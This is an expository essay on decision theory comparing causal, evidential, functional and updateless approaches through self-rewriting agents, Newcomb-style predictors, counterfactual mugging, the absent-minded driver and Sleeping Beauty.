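An agent can have good reason to give up a sound decision procedure. Yudkowsky imagines a superintelligence that reads an agent's thoughts and will kill the agent's daughter unless the agent chooses between two boxes by alphabetical order. A maximiser that can rewrite itself will adopt that rule, but this is no argument for choosing alphabetically. Carlsmith (2021), in *Can you control the past?*, rejects CDT but makes a similar point in its defence. If somebody will pay you millions to believe that Paris is in Ohio, acquiring the belief may be worth it, but the belief is still false. Joyce's fictional causal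 theorist, Rachel, concedes that she wishes she were the type to take one box. She envies the options that such people face but still thinks they choose badly.

Yudkowsky therefore restricts the problems that count. In a decision-determined problem, the payoffs depend on what the agent chooses, or is disposed to choose, in decisions it really faces, and on nothing else about the agent. The alphabetical case is not like this, because the superintelligence cares how the agent arrives at its choice. Newcomb's problem is decision-determined if the predictor cares only about the choice. (Nozick's original falls just short, since his predictor leaves the box empty for anyone she expects to toss a coin.)

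Action-determined problems are a narrower class, in which payoffs depend only on acts the agent has already performed. No agent outperforms a causal agent on these. On decision-determined problems, no agent outperforms the one Yudkowsky calls Gloria, who works out what each disposition would earn and acts on the best. A causal agent with enough warning can match Gloria by precommitting. Gloria does better when they learn of the problem only after the prediction, because the causal agent then considers it too late to affect what is in the box.

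A causal agent uses its own standards to choose a successor, so what it would turn itself into doesn't depend on who is right about which problems are fair. A two-boxer may still reopen that old dispute by saying that only action-determined problems are fair.

### The rewrite at 7 pm

Suppose that at 7 pm a causal agent can replace its decision procedure with any other. It knows it will later face Newcomb's problem twice, each time with a different predictor who is never wrong. The early predictor scanned its code at 6 pm. She saw only the old code, but from it she could work out what the agent would write at 7 pm and how the new program would choose. The late predictor will scan the new code at 8 pm. Let p be the agent's probability that the early predictor has filled her box.

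| Boxes the successor takes | Value as the causal agent calculates it at 7 pm | What the successor receives |
|---|---|---|
| One from each predictor | $1,000,000 × p + $1,000,000 | $2,000,000 |
| Two from the early, one from the late | $1,000,000 × p + $1,001,000 | $1,001,000 |
| One from the early, two from the late | $1,000,000 × p + $1,000 | $1,001,000 |
| Two from each predictor | $1,000,000 × p + $2,000 | $2,000 |

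Nothing the agent does at 7 pm can affect a scan at 6 pm, so the agent uses the same p in every row. Whatever p is, the best successor takes two boxes from the early predictor and one from the late predictor. The early predictor foresaw this and left her box empty, so the successor earns $1,000 from her and $1,000,000 from the late predictor, for a total of $1,001,000. An FDT agent takes one box both times and earns $2,000,000.

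This successor is known as Son-of-CDT. Arbital's *Son of CDT*, a short entry on an explanatory website, describes it as acting as if it controlled only things that are both logically correlated with its acts and causally downstream of its creation. Any agents it builds inherit the same cut-off.

The causal agent writes in an exception for early scans even though the early predictor will foresee it and leave her box empty. This may seem perverse, but the agent would count the empty box against the exception only if it treated its choice at 7 pm as settling what she foresaw at 6 pm, and an agent that reasoned this way would have taken one box to begin with. Vladimir Nesov, commenting on Carlsmith's essay, describes a causal agent as growing numb to whatever drops out of its causal future. Rewriting itself stops the agent from becoming indifferent to more things, but does not make it care again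 about those it has already stopped caring about.

### Copies and blackmailers

Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, reach the same successor using the prisoner's dilemma. They were asking whether the designers of an intelligent system could leave it to repair its own decision theory. In their version of the game, two cooperators get 2 each and two defectors get 1 each. If only one player defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets nothing. The agent may rewrite itself at time 1. At time 2 somebody copies it, at time 3 each copy may rewrite itself, and at time 4 the copies play each other.

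At time 1 a causal agent rewrites itself to cooperate, because the copy will inherit the change and both will get 2 instead of 1. If it misses this chance, it won't rewrite itself at time 3, because the copy is by then causally separate and the agent gains 1 more by defecting whatever the copy does. The agent has the same preferences and maximises expected utility at both times, but it calculates the consequences of its acts from a different starting point. At time 1 it would give up some utility to prevent this shift. So a causal agent that can rewrite itself at any time t will make its successor always choose by the causal consequences as calculated from t.

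The cut-off matters for as long as problems that began before t continue, as Soares and Fallenstein's retro-blackmail case shows. A researcher holds a copy of a wealthy agent's original source code. She can release a virus that will cost the agent and herself $150 million each unless the agent pays her $100 million. She will release it only if she is confident of payment. After she obtains the code but before she decides, the agent has a chance to rewrite itself, and she has to predict from the original code whether and how it will.

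An agent that would rewrite itself to refuse payment is safe, because the researcher would only lose by releasing the virus. A causal agent, however, treats the probability of an attack, q, as fixed whatever it chooses. Its expected loss is $100 million × q if it stays willing to pay and $150 million × q if it rewrites itself to refuse. It therefore stays willing to pay, the researcher foresees this and attacks, and the agent loses $100 million. A causal agent that is certain of an attack would even pay $49 million to keep anyone from patching it. An earlier chance to rewrite itself wouldn't help, because nothing the agent does after its creation changes what its original code implies.

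Yudkowsky and Soares claim that an FDT agent refuses to pay a blackmailer who can predict its actions, even after receiving the demand and without having precommitted. When it imagines paying, it imagines being the kind of agent that blackmailers seek out. For the same reason, it doesn't want to switch to CDT just long enough to pay. Yudkowsky and Soares believe that FDT is, "so far as we know", reflectively stable in fair problems.

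Yudkowsky claims that causal and evidential agents will choose to imitate a timeless agent "on a large class of problems". He has in mind a choice between imitating and staying the same. If those were its only options at 7 pm, the causal agent would imitate, which it values at $998,000 more than keeping its old code. If it had every option, it would choose Son-of-CDT, which it values at $1,000 more than imitating. Yudkowsky allows for this, noting that the agent might prefer some third algorithm.

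The class cannot include all decision-determined problems. Retro-blackmail is decision-determined, since the blackmailer cares only about whether the agent will pay, but a causal agent facing her would rather stay as it is than imitate. The claim holds for a causal agent if the problem is decision-determined and every relevant scan, copy or prediction depends causally on the rewritten code. If an agent rewrites itself early, most of its problems may meet this condition. But exceptions can still arise years later, because someone may use an old copy of its code.

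An evidential agent has a different cut-off. At 7 pm, writing a successor that takes one box from everybody is evidence that the early predictor filled her box, so the agent writes that successor and collects the full $2,000,000. It goes wrong over evidence it already has. If both of Newcomb's boxes are transparent, it will commit to taking one box before it sees the contents but not afterwards. In Newcomb's Soda, before the drink, it will rewrite itself to eat vanilla. After the drink it won't, because deciding on that rewrite would itself be bad news.

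### Selling boxes to a causal agent

A two-boxer can dismiss the missing million in Newcomb's problem because it was never there for her to take. In *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) look instead for a case in which a causal agent hands over money it could have kept.

A seller offers two boxes at $1 each, and the buyer may take one or neither. Yesterday she put $3 into each box that she predicted the buyer would not take. Her predictions are right 75% of the time, and both parties know it. Whichever box the buyer takes, it contains money with a probability of only 25%, so the seller's expected profit is

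$1 − 0.25 × $3 = $0.25

An evidential agent buys nothing. A causal agent reasons from the probabilities it has before choosing. Let p₁ and p₂ be the probabilities that the seller predicted a purchase of box 1 or box 2, and p₀ the probability that she predicted no purchase. Box 1 contains money with probability p₀ + p₂, and box 2 with probability p₀ + p₁. These sum to 1 + p₀, so at least one is ½ or more. The agent therefore expects a net gain of at least ½ × $3 − $1 = $0.50 from one of the boxes, and buys it. Once it has paid, it agrees with the seller that the box is probably empty.

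Oesterheld and Conitzer then add a stage that turns the expected loss into a certain one. The seller predicts on Sunday and will offer the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday she offers to cancel the sale for $0.20. The causal agent forecasts its own choice on Tuesday as it would any other event, so it expects to buy a box and lose $0.25 on average. It pays the $0.20, although it could have kept all its money by declining both offers.

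The effect of precommitment depends on when the buyer binds itself. If it can do so before Sunday's prediction, it will commit to buying nothing and lose nothing, because a commitment to either box would cause the seller to leave that box empty three times out of four. Binding on Monday removes the certain loss, as Oesterheld and Conitzer point out, since a plan to decline both offers is plainly better than a plan to pay. But the prediction is already in place by then, and the causal agent still thinks that one of the boxes is worth at least $0.50 more than it costs. It will therefore bind itself to buy that box, replacing a certain loss of $0.20 with an expected loss of $0.25.

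One could also revise CDT so that the agent always follows the plan it would have committed to before its first decision, whether or not it had the means to commit. Oesterheld and Conitzer doubt that this would work. Suppose that on Thursday an agent decides whether to eat a peppermint, on Friday a predictor scans it, and on Saturday it faces Newcomb's problem. Under the revised theory it takes one box, because its first decision came before the scan. If it had never faced the peppermint decision, it would take two boxes, because its first decision would have come after the scan. Son-of-CDT doesn't depend on such irrelevant earlier decisions, since its cut-off is the moment when somebody actually wrote it.

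### Causalist replies

In *More troublesome sequential choices*, Schwarz denies that buying a box is rational under CDT properly understood. On the version he prefers, a choice must still maximise expected utility once the agent is confident of making it. No option in the seller's game meets this condition, because an agent about to buy box 1 should expect the money to be in box 2, and an agent about to buy nothing should expect money in both. The agent should therefore stay undecided, and if the seller cannot foresee how the indecision will end, the agent makes a profit on average. If she can foresee it, no state of mind is stable, and Schwarz thinks that either declining is better or the norms of rationality don't settle the matter. Oesterheld and Conitzer anticipate much of this. They let the seller leave both boxes empty whenever she predicts that the buyer will randomise, and point out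 that she can predict a deterministic program whose code she has read.

Arif Ahmed, a philosopher who defends EDT, argues in *Sequential Choice and the Agent's Perspective* (2018) that sequences of choices refute CDT. When a causal agent chooses an act, it ignores what the act is evidence for, unless the act would cause it. Once it has acted, it relies on that evidence in later decisions. Ahmed argues that one can therefore construct problems in which a causal agent is certain to lose. He traces the fault to the idea that agents view their own options from a special perspective, in which they cannot see, or need not consider, connections that any observer can see.

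In *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory*, Schwarz discusses Newcomb Insurance, one of Ahmed's cases. The transparent box is empty, and the opaque box contains $100 if a highly reliable predictor forecast one-boxing. After choosing, but before seeing inside the opaque box, the agent must bet on the forecast. A bet that it was accurate wins $25 or loses $75, and a bet that it was mistaken wins $75 or loses $25.

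| Plan | Predictor forecast one-boxing | Predictor forecast two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| One box, bet on accuracy | $125 | −$75 |
| One box, bet on a mistake | $75 | $75 |
| Two boxes, bet on accuracy | $25 | $25 |
| Two boxes, bet on a mistake | $175 | −$25 |

When betting, a causal agent trusts the predictor and bets that the prediction was right. But each plan that includes this bet pays $50 less, in both columns, than the plan that reverses both choices. Two-boxers tell us never to choose an act when we know some particular alternative would have paid more. Ahmed argues that whatever supports this rule for single acts also supports it for sequences, where a causal agent breaks it.

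Schwarz replies that an agent controls only its present choice and should treat its future acts like those of another person. Two prisoners who defect would both have done better by cooperating, but neither could bring that about alone. Similarly, an agent choosing boxes cannot also place the later bet, so knowing that another combination would have paid more does not help it choose. The plan an agent would choose can therefore differ from the acts it should perform, even if its preferences never change.

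This is a good defence of an agent that cannot bind itself. An agent that can rewrite itself controls both choices, and the table shows that this can be a disadvantage if the prediction has already been made. By Schwarz's calculation, the only stable attitude for an agent choosing a whole plan is indecision, which is worth $75. An agent that makes the choices one at a time can settle on taking one box and betting on accuracy, and expect about $125. As with the boxes on Monday, being able to commit only after the prediction leaves a causal agent worse off.

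Schwarz finds a case from the philosopher Dmitri Gallow harder to explain away. An agent takes one of three boxes, A, B or C, and may then pay $60 to swap it for the next in order, with A following C. A predictor has put nothing into the box she expects the agent to end up with, $100 into the next and a debt of $100 into the remaining one. Suppose the agent holds A. If it expects to swap, it should think that A contains the debt and B nothing, so swapping saves $40. If it expects to keep A, it should think that B contains $100, so swapping gains $40. It therefore swaps either way and, against a reliable predictor, loses $60, while an evidential agent keeps its box and breaks even. Schwarz answers that the set-up favours evidential agents, much as Newcomb's problem does, because the predictor puts the debt into the box first taken by an agent she expects to swap.

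Defenders of CDT can also blame such losses on the agent's inability to bind itself. Soares and Fallenstein cite 2010 work on binding by Christopher Meacham, who examined this defence and recommended rejecting it. The defence is too weak for the cases here, because the buyer loses money in expectation even when the sale involves only one decision, and the victim of retro-blackmail can bind itself but prefers not to.

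### What Son-of-CDT maximises

The post *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"* suggests that logical theories are about which commitments to make, and that all sides might agree on these. Everyone accepts, for instance, that an agent benefits from committing in advance not to pay a blackmailer who threatens only those she expects to pay. But an agent has to evaluate commitments from some standpoint. If it evaluates them by their causal consequences from now on, it adopts Son-of-CDT, which still pays the retro-blackmailer.

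Let π again stand for a policy, here the successor's, and let E₇ be an expectation under the beliefs that the causal agent holds at 7 pm. It writes the successor whose policy maximises

E₇(V | do(SUCCESSOR = π))

Son-of-CDT is therefore a policy-level maximiser. At 9 pm, when the late predictor's box is already full, it turns down the extra $1,000, which no causal agent ranking single acts would do. Its policy still rests on causal reasoning, because the original agent chose the policy whose installation it expected to have the best effects. Son-of-CDT is also an expected-utility maximiser because the original agent ranked successors by expected utility, so the rewrite gives no new support to the independence axiom.

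The time at which a causal agent rewrites itself permanently affects its later choices. Suppose two causal agents have the same utility function and beliefs about the world, but one rewrites itself at 5 pm and the other at 7 pm. If an accurate predictor scans them both at 6 pm, the first will take one box and find $1,000,000, and the second will take two and find $1,000, even if the predictor waits ten years to offer them the boxes.

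## Choosing a whole policy before observing anything

Under updateless decision theory, an agent always follows the policy that is best by the beliefs it held before it observed anything, so it makes no difference when the agent rewrites itself. It can work out the policy when it has to act, provided that it uses those original beliefs.

Those original beliefs are the agent's prior. If E₀ is an expectation under the prior, the rule is

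UDT: choose the π that maximises E₀(V | do(POLICY = π))

The causal agent that rewrote itself at 7 pm used a similar rule, but it calculated expected utility from its beliefs at 7 pm, whereas UDT uses the prior. UDT also evaluates the agent's whole pattern of responses, wherever anyone runs or predicts it, instead of the program that the agent installs. A UDT agent therefore takes one box even when the predictor scanned it at 6 pm.

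### From single outputs to whole mappings

In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, the 2009 post that proposed UDT, Dai describes a program S that can read its own source code. It receives an input X, which contains all its memories and sensory data, and must return an output Y. The world is also a program, and S runs inside it. Since S may not know which program the world is, it works with a list of candidates. It has a utility function over the ways these programs might run, and a "mathematical intuition" that estimates how they would run if S returned a given output.

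McAllister (2011) wrote out two versions in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*. E is one possible joint history of all the candidate programs, U(E) is its utility, and M is the probability that the mathematical intuition assigns to E.

UDT1: on receiving X, return the Y that maximises Σ M(X, Y, E) · U(E)

UDT1.1: find the mapping f from inputs to outputs that maximises Σ M(f, E) · U(E), and on receiving X return f(X)

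Neither version discards the histories in which S receives an input other than X. But a UDT1 agent chooses its output for one input at a time, and Dai found that this can fail when two identical agents receive different inputs and have to give different outputs. Suppose one copy sees the number 1 and the other sees 2, each must pick A or B, and they win $10 each if their picks differ. Under UDT1, the copy that sees 1 has to guess what the program returns on 2. The copy that sees 2 has the same problem, so if both break the tie in the same way, they win nothing. Under UDT1.1, each copy compares the four possible mappings from inputs to outputs, finds two that win, and uses a fixed rule to choose one, say A for 1 and B for 2. Yudkowsky and Soares mention in a footnote that they also prefer a version of FDT that ranks policies, because it makes a difference in some problems with several agents.

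Dai's utility function covers the whole list of programs. If what the agent wants to happen in one program doesn't depend on what happens in another, the function splits into a weight for each program and a separate utility for each program's history. The rule with E₀ is this special case, with the weights serving as the prior. In the general case, the agent averages only because it is unsure about mathematics, and Dai called even this use of expected utility a "temporary placeholder".

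An agent that never updates can still learn. In Dai's example, an urn holds five red and five white balls. Before each draw, the agent must state the probability that the ball will be red, and it gets a logarithmic score, which rewards accurate probabilities. The part of its policy that applies after one red ball affects the score only in the orderings that begin with red, and in 4/9 of those the second ball is also red. The best policy therefore prescribes 4/9, the same answer as Bayesian updating. UDT and ordinary updating agree in most problems because an answer given after one observation affects only the cases where that observation occurs. They differ when it also affects what happens after another observation.

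A comment under Dai's post concerns whose standpoint should be used to judge a policy. In its example, two people each design a program that will face Newcomb's problem and similar tests separately, then play one prisoner's dilemma against the other program without either seeing the other's code. Designers who would themselves defect in such a game will want their programs to defect, even if that requires an exception to UDT. The proposed rule, which needs no exceptions, is that the program should return whatever its creator would have put in a table of answers to every possible input. Another reader named this "pass the buck" decision theory. If the creator ranks tables by their causal effects, the rule gives Son-of-CDT.

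### Paying after the coin has fallen

Yudkowsky and Soares discuss a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit in which most people find it natural to follow a policy. An agent is dying in the desert. A driver offers to take the agent to the city if it promises to withdraw $1,000 there and give her the money. She can't enforce the promise, but she detects lies with 99% accuracy. Death would be as bad for the agent as losing $1,000,000.

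Once in the city, causal and evidential agents see nothing to gain by paying. They know this in the desert, so they can't honestly promise to pay, and the driver usually leaves them there. The expected cost is 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,990 for a policy of paying and 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000 for a policy of not paying.

Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes has the same structure, if the predictor fills the second box only for agents she expects to take that box alone when they see it full. An FDT agent that sees the full box takes only that one, although the more common view is that one should take both. When the agent imagines taking both, it changes the output of its function for the input "full", and in that imagined world the predictor has probably shown it an empty box. With a 99% accurate predictor, and assuming that the agent takes both boxes if the second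 is empty, one-boxing on a full box is worth $990,010 on average and two-boxing is worth $11,000.

In both of these cases, the agent that gives up $1,000 is usually alive or rich because it is the kind of agent that would give it up. In the counterfactual mugging, the agent that pays has gained nothing from being that kind of agent. Vladimir Nesov introduced the problem in March 2009, five months before Dai's post, according to the *Timeline of decision theory*. A reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, she asks the agent for $100. If it lands tails, she gives the agent $10,000, but only if she predicts that it would have paid on heads. The coin has landed heads, the predictor has explained all this, and the agent doesn't expect to meet her or anyone like her again.

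| Policy | Heads | Tails | Expected value before the toss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay if asked | −$100 | $10,000 | $4,950 |
| Refuse if asked | $0 | $0 | $0 |

The table assumes a perfect predictor, but paying is still the better policy with a very poor one. If she is right with probability r about both agents who pay and agents who don't, paying raises the chance of the prize on tails from 1 − r to r. The expected gain, ½ × (2r − 1) × $10,000, exceeds the expected cost of $50 when r is above 50.5%.

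After the coin has landed heads, paying loses $100 for certain. LessWrong's encyclopedia entry *Updateless Decision Theory* notes that causal and evidential agents both refuse, although they would have agreed to pay if asked beforehand. A TDT agent also refuses, because it updates on the result. It understands that the predictor's forecast depends on the output of its own computation. But the forecast matters only on tails, which now has a probability of zero, so the agent compares losing $100 with losing nothing.

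Before the toss, a TDT agent would rewrite itself to pay, so TDT is not reflectively stable in this problem. Yudkowsky's claims for his theory may still hold, since he restricted them to problems whose payoffs depend on decisions the agent really faces, and on tails nobody asks the agent for $100.

A UDT agent pays. Its decision "logically affects both heads-universe and tails-universe", as *Another attempt to explain UDT* puts it, and the two universes keep equal weight even after the agent learns that the coin landed heads. The FDT formula also recommends paying, because it treats the observation as an input to the function and leaves the probabilities of heads and tails at one half.

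Choosing a policy in advance doesn't always lead an agent to hand over money. In XOR blackmail, a case that Yudkowsky and Soares take from Soares and Fallenstein, an agent has heard a rumour that termites are about to cost her $1,000,000. An honest predictor, who knows whether the rumour is true, sends her a letter demanding $1,000. The predictor sends the letter only if exactly one of two things holds: the rumour is false and the agent will pay on receiving the letter, or the rumour is true and she will not pay. An evidential agent who receives the letter pays, because paying would prove that she has no termites. Let t be the prior probability of termites. The expected cost of a policy of paying is $1,000,000 × t + $1,000 × (1 − t), while that of refusing is only $1,000,000 × t. An agent ranking policies therefore refuses. A causal agent also refuses, because the letter has no effect on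 the termites.

Yudkowsky and Soares offer two arguments for acting on the policy one would have chosen in advance. The first is that if it is rational to precommit to an act, it should also be rational to behave predictably as though one had. The second is that a rational agent should never expect free information to make it worse off. An evidential agent facing the transparent boxes would pay for a blindfold, whereas an agent that ranks policies can choose a policy of acting the same way whatever it sees.

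A commenter on *indexical uncertainty and the Axiom of Independence*, another of Dai's 2009 posts, thinks the mugging confuses two programming tasks. In the first, a program that prints 1 loses $100, while in the second it gains $10,000 or loses $100 with equal probability. The right answer is 0 for the first task and 1 for the second, and he sees no reason why both must have the same answer. After the toss, he would keep the $100 and, if he expected more such predictors, make himself trustworthy from then on.

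Nesov replies that any program one could write after learning the result could also have been written before, as a clause that takes effect if the coin lands heads. An agent that puts off the decision is already running some such clause. This is right, but it doesn't settle which expectation we should use to judge the clause. The refuser can accept that his policy had an expected value of zero before the toss, and still say that this value stopped mattering to him when the coin landed.

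Another commenter objects that the game is over, and that nobody can gain money in one branch by giving it up in another. Nesov answers with an example of an exchange between branches. A coin toss determines whether agent A or agent B comes to exist, and each can produce either 1 unit of benefit for itself or 3 for the other. Before the toss, each agent's expected benefit is ½ if both serve themselves and 1½ if both serve each other. The exchange works only if each agent can tell what the other would have done, which the predictor makes possible in the counterfactual mugging. But the agent that actually exists receives nothing from the exchange, so anyone who rejects paying the mugger can reject this for the same reason.

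### Does paying violate independence?

Some people conclude that an agent that pays in the mugging cannot be an expected-utility maximiser. Let K be keeping one's money, L losing $100, and M whatever happens on tails. The agent prefers K to L, since it wouldn't give $100 to a stranger for nothing. In the mugging, paying appears to be the lottery {L, ½; M, ½}, and refusing appears to be the lottery {K, ½; M, ½}. The agent chooses the first, but the independence axiom requires it to choose the second, because M is the same in both lotteries and should cancel.

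But M is $10,000 if the agent's policy is to pay and $0 if its policy is to refuse, so the lotteries are {−$100, ½; $10,000, ½} and {$0, ½; $0, ½}, which have no common component. Independence constrains the ranking of two such lotteries only through the agent's other preferences.

We can test whether the agent respects the axiom by fixing the payoff on tails. If the predictor gives $10,000 on tails whatever the agent would have done, a policy of paying is worth $4,950 and a policy of refusing is worth $5,000. If she gives nothing on tails, paying is worth −$50 and refusing is worth $0. A UDT agent refuses in both cases, as independence requires. It pays only when its answer on heads changes what it gets on tails.

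Describing M as a single prize, "$10,000 on condition that I would have paid", doesn't restore the common component, because the outcome it describes depends on the policy. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem assigns a utility to each outcome, and an agent can't assign one to M if M is $10,000 in one option and nothing in the other. Savage's sure-thing principle doesn't help either, because the two policies have different results whichever way the coin lands.

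The agent violates act-level maximisation. After heads, given updated beliefs and a utility that depends on the agent's own money in the actual branch, refusing has an expected utility of 0 and paying has −100, yet the agent pays. An observer who recorded only its choices after the toss would see it refuse to give a stranger $100 but give the predictor $100, with the same money at stake each time. The agent still maximises expected utility over whole policies, because it chooses the policy worth $4,950.

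An agent that pays the mugger violates separability. When it chooses, the only outcomes still possible are losing $100 and not losing it, but it bases its choice on something else. Independence is a condition on how an agent ranks lotteries, whereas separability is a condition on how it makes a sequence of choices. Gustafsson needs separability as a premise to derive independence, so an agent that pays satisfies the conclusion of his argument while rejecting one of its premises.

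The agent satisfies independence because the UDT formula averages utilities. Paying in the mugging doesn't require this, since an agent could rank the lotteries attached to policies by a rule that breaks the axiom and still pay. In the thread under Dai's post, Nesov says that agents should compare whole strategies by expected utility "or some other order to that effect". A further question is whether an agent without separability has any remaining reason to satisfy independence.

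### The absent-minded driver

A policy must prescribe the same act at any two decision points that look identical to the agent. *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 1997) introduced the standard example of this.

A driver is going home along a motorway with two exits. The first leads to a bad neighbourhood, worth 0 to him. The second leads home, worth 4. If he passes both, he spends the night at a motel, worth 1. The exits look the same, and when he reaches one he can't remember whether he has already passed another.

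If he always exits, he gets 0, and if he always continues, he gets 1. No fixed act takes him home, because that requires continuing once and exiting once. But he can randomise. If he continues with probability p at each exit, he leaves at the first with probability 1 − p, at the second with probability p(1 − p), and misses both with probability p². The expected value is

0 × (1 − p) + 4 × p(1 − p) + 1 × p² = 4p − 3p²

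This is highest where 4 − 6p = 0, at p = 2/3, and its value there is 4/3.

A strict preference for randomising looks like a violation of independence. An agent that satisfies independence never prefers a mixture of two options to both of them, because the mixture's expected utility lies between theirs. The driver prefers a randomising policy, worth 4/3, to always exiting and to always continuing.

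But his policy is not a mixture of those two. To mix them, he would have to toss a coin once before setting off and use the result at both exits. If he continued with probability q, the trip would be worth 1 × q + 0 × (1 − q), which is never more than 1, because neither policy in the mixture gets him home. When he randomises separately at each exit, the two results can differ, and he gets home with probability 2/9, ends up in the bad neighbourhood with probability 1/3 and ends up at the motel with probability 4/9. He ranks this lottery above the others by its expected utility, so he satisfies independence.

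Piccione and Rubinstein's concern was that the driver might change his mind on the road. Suppose he has considered only the two fixed plans and settled on always continuing. *Paradox of the absentminded driver* reproduces a passage in which they point out that, on reaching an exit, he will think it equally likely to be the first or the second. Exiting then has an expected value of ½ × 0 + ½ × 4 = 2, against 1 for continuing. He wants to abandon his plan, though he has learned nothing new and his preferences haven't changed. If he then infers that he would also have exited earlier, he must conclude that this is the first exit and that he ought to continue after all.

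Aumann, Hart and Perry, in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, deny that there is any paradox. They accept that the driver has different things to consider when planning and when acting, but find no inconsistency between the two stages. *The Forgetful Passenger* summarises their result as showing that the decision that is optimal at the planning stage is also optimal at the action stage.

Suppose the driver has adopted the best plan, which is to continue at each exit with probability p = 2/3. In every three trips, he reaches the first exit three times and the second twice on average, so when he finds himself at an exit, he assigns probability 3/5 to its being the first. He controls only what he does now and assumes he will follow the plan at the other exit. If this is the first exit, exiting gets him 0, while continuing gets him 4 with probability 1/3 and 1 with probability 2/3, for an average of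 2. If this is the second, exiting gets him 4 and continuing gets him 1.

Exit now: 3/5 × 0 + 2/5 × 4 = 8/5

Continue now: 3/5 × 2 + 2/5 × 1 = 8/5

A driver who starts with the best available plan is indifferent, so he has no reason to depart from it. The driver who wanted to change his mind had started with a worse plan.

In *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox* (1997), Piccione and Rubinstein classified the replies to their original paper and explained that they had meant to expose faults in the usual model of decisions with imperfect recall. The model leaves open whether a driver at an exit chooses for that exit alone or for both. Arbital's *Absent-Minded Driver dilemma* treats the case as related to Newcomb's problem, with the logical dependence coming from imperfect memory alone, without a predictor or a copy. The same decision process runs at both exits on the same input, so an agent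 that chooses the output of the process chooses for both.

### Uncertainty about where one is

The driver knows what the motorway is like but not where on it he is. Uncertainty about one's place or time within the world is called indexical. Two months before he proposed UDT, Dai argued in *indexical uncertainty and the Axiom of Independence* that indexical uncertainty undermines the independence axiom.

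His argument starts from the reason for accepting the axiom. Normally, the p in a lottery is the probability that one possible world is the actual one. What would have happened in the other worlds shouldn't affect what the agent prefers in the actual one, because only that one is real. If p is instead the probability of being at a particular place, the other places are real too. What happens there can interact with what happens here, either physically or because the agent cares about the combination.

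Dai illustrates this with a game. Somebody copies you while you sleep, and you and the copy wake in identical rooms, each with three buttons. Button A gives whoever presses it vaccine A, and button B gives vaccine B. Button C gives vaccine A to the original and vaccine B to the copy. You want at least one of you to receive an effective vaccine. Suppose exactly one of the vaccines works and you have no idea which.

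You should clearly press C. If you both press A, there is a 50% chance that neither of you is protected, and the same is true of B. If you both press C, one of you is certain to be protected. From inside the room, though, pressing C gives you an even chance of each vaccine, so it looks like a half-and-half mixture of A and B. Since you are indifferent between A and B, independence implies that you should also be indifferent between either of them and the mixture.

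Dai considered two ways of fitting this into expected-utility theory. The first is to list the local consequences of each button, such as "I receive vaccine A". But these have no utility of their own, because whether you want vaccine A depends on what your copy gets. The second is to list the global consequences, such as "we both receive vaccine A". These have utilities, but the consequences are the same whichever room you are in, so the probability of being the original plays no part in the decision. He concluded that such probabilities would need a new meaning, defined by their use in some extended decision theory.

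On the global description, the case works like the driver's. "One of us receives A and the other B" is a third outcome that neither of the other buttons produces, so pressing C is not a mixture of them. The agent ranks three policies by their chances of success, ½, ½ and 1, and independence holds among them. Dai's example therefore counts against applying the axiom to indexical probabilities as if they were ordinary ones, but not against applying it to policies. A reader in the thread wondered what was so interesting about the case, which he reduced to a game where two people in separate rooms each win $100 if they press buttons for different numbers. The buttons are "1", "2" and "my room number".

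Nesov's comment in that thread describes the approach UDT later took. The agent compares whole strategies, and uncertainty about its location becomes a constraint: a strategy must prescribe the same act in situations the agent can't tell apart. He also thought Dai's point extended to every kind of uncertainty, since agents in different possible worlds can affect each other by predicting each other. The counterfactual mugging has this structure, and there too the independence axiom still holds if the agent ranks policies.

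### Beliefs about location that recover the best policy

Act-level reasoning can sometimes reproduce the best advance policy if the agent forms its indexical beliefs in the right way. The standard test case is Sleeping Beauty. Experimenters put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. On heads, they wake her on Monday only. On tails, they wake her on Monday, erase her memory of that day, and wake her again on Tuesday. Halfers say that when she wakes, she should assign heads a probability of ½, because she has learned nothing she didn't expect. Thirders say ⅓, because if the experiment were run many times, only a third of her awakenings would follow heads.

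Suppose that at each awakening a bookmaker offers Beauty a bet that wins $10 on tails and loses a larger sum on heads. On tails, he makes the offer twice. How much she values accepting depends on her probabilities and her decision theory. If she follows EDT, she treats accepting now as evidence that she also accepts on the other day, so she counts winnings of $20 on tails. If she follows CDT, she holds the other day's choice fixed and counts only the $10 from the current bet.

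| Value of accepting | Bet loses $30 on heads | Bet loses $15 on heads |
|---|---|---|
| Policy of accepting, judged on Sunday | −$5.00 | $2.50 |
| CDT with thirder beliefs | −$3.33 | $1.67 |
| EDT with halfer beliefs | −$5.00 | $2.50 |
| EDT with thirder beliefs | $3.33 | $8.33 |
| CDT with halfer beliefs | −$10.00 | −$2.50 |

The best policy to choose on Sunday is to decline the first bet and accept the second. Causal thirders and evidential halfers do that. An evidential thirder counts the second awakening twice, once in her probabilities and again in her winnings, so she accepts a bet she should decline. A causal halfer doesn't count it at all, so she declines a bet she should accept. The philosopher R. A. Briggs concluded in 2010 that causal decision theorists should be thirders and evidential decision theorists should be halfers, because a bookmaker can exploit the other two pairings.

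The absent-minded driver gives the same result. A causal thirder uses the calculation that made exiting and continuing worth 8/5 each, so he is content with p = 2/3. An evidential halfer keeps the original probabilities of the possible trips, because every trip includes at least one exit. He expects to do the same thing at both exits, so he maximises 4p − 3p² and also arrives at 2/3. An evidential thirder gives double weight to the trips on which he reaches both exits. He maximises

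(8p − 6p²) / (1 + p)

and continues with a probability of about 0.53, which was worth only about 1.28 at the start.

Oesterheld and Conitzer later extended the analysis to games of imperfect recall in general. A causal thirder can always follow the best advance policy without wanting to deviate, and so can an evidential halfer, given a suitable generalisation of halfing. But either kind of agent may also be content with a worse policy.

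For a causal thirder, this can happen even with a single driver. If the payoffs are changed to 1 for the first exit, 0 for the second and 2 for missing both, the best policy is always to continue, which is worth 2. But a driver who expects to exit will be certain that he is at the first exit. He treats his act at the second exit as fixed, so he expects to leave there and get 0 if he continues. He therefore exits now and gets 1. An evidential halfer avoids this because he considers changing both acts together.

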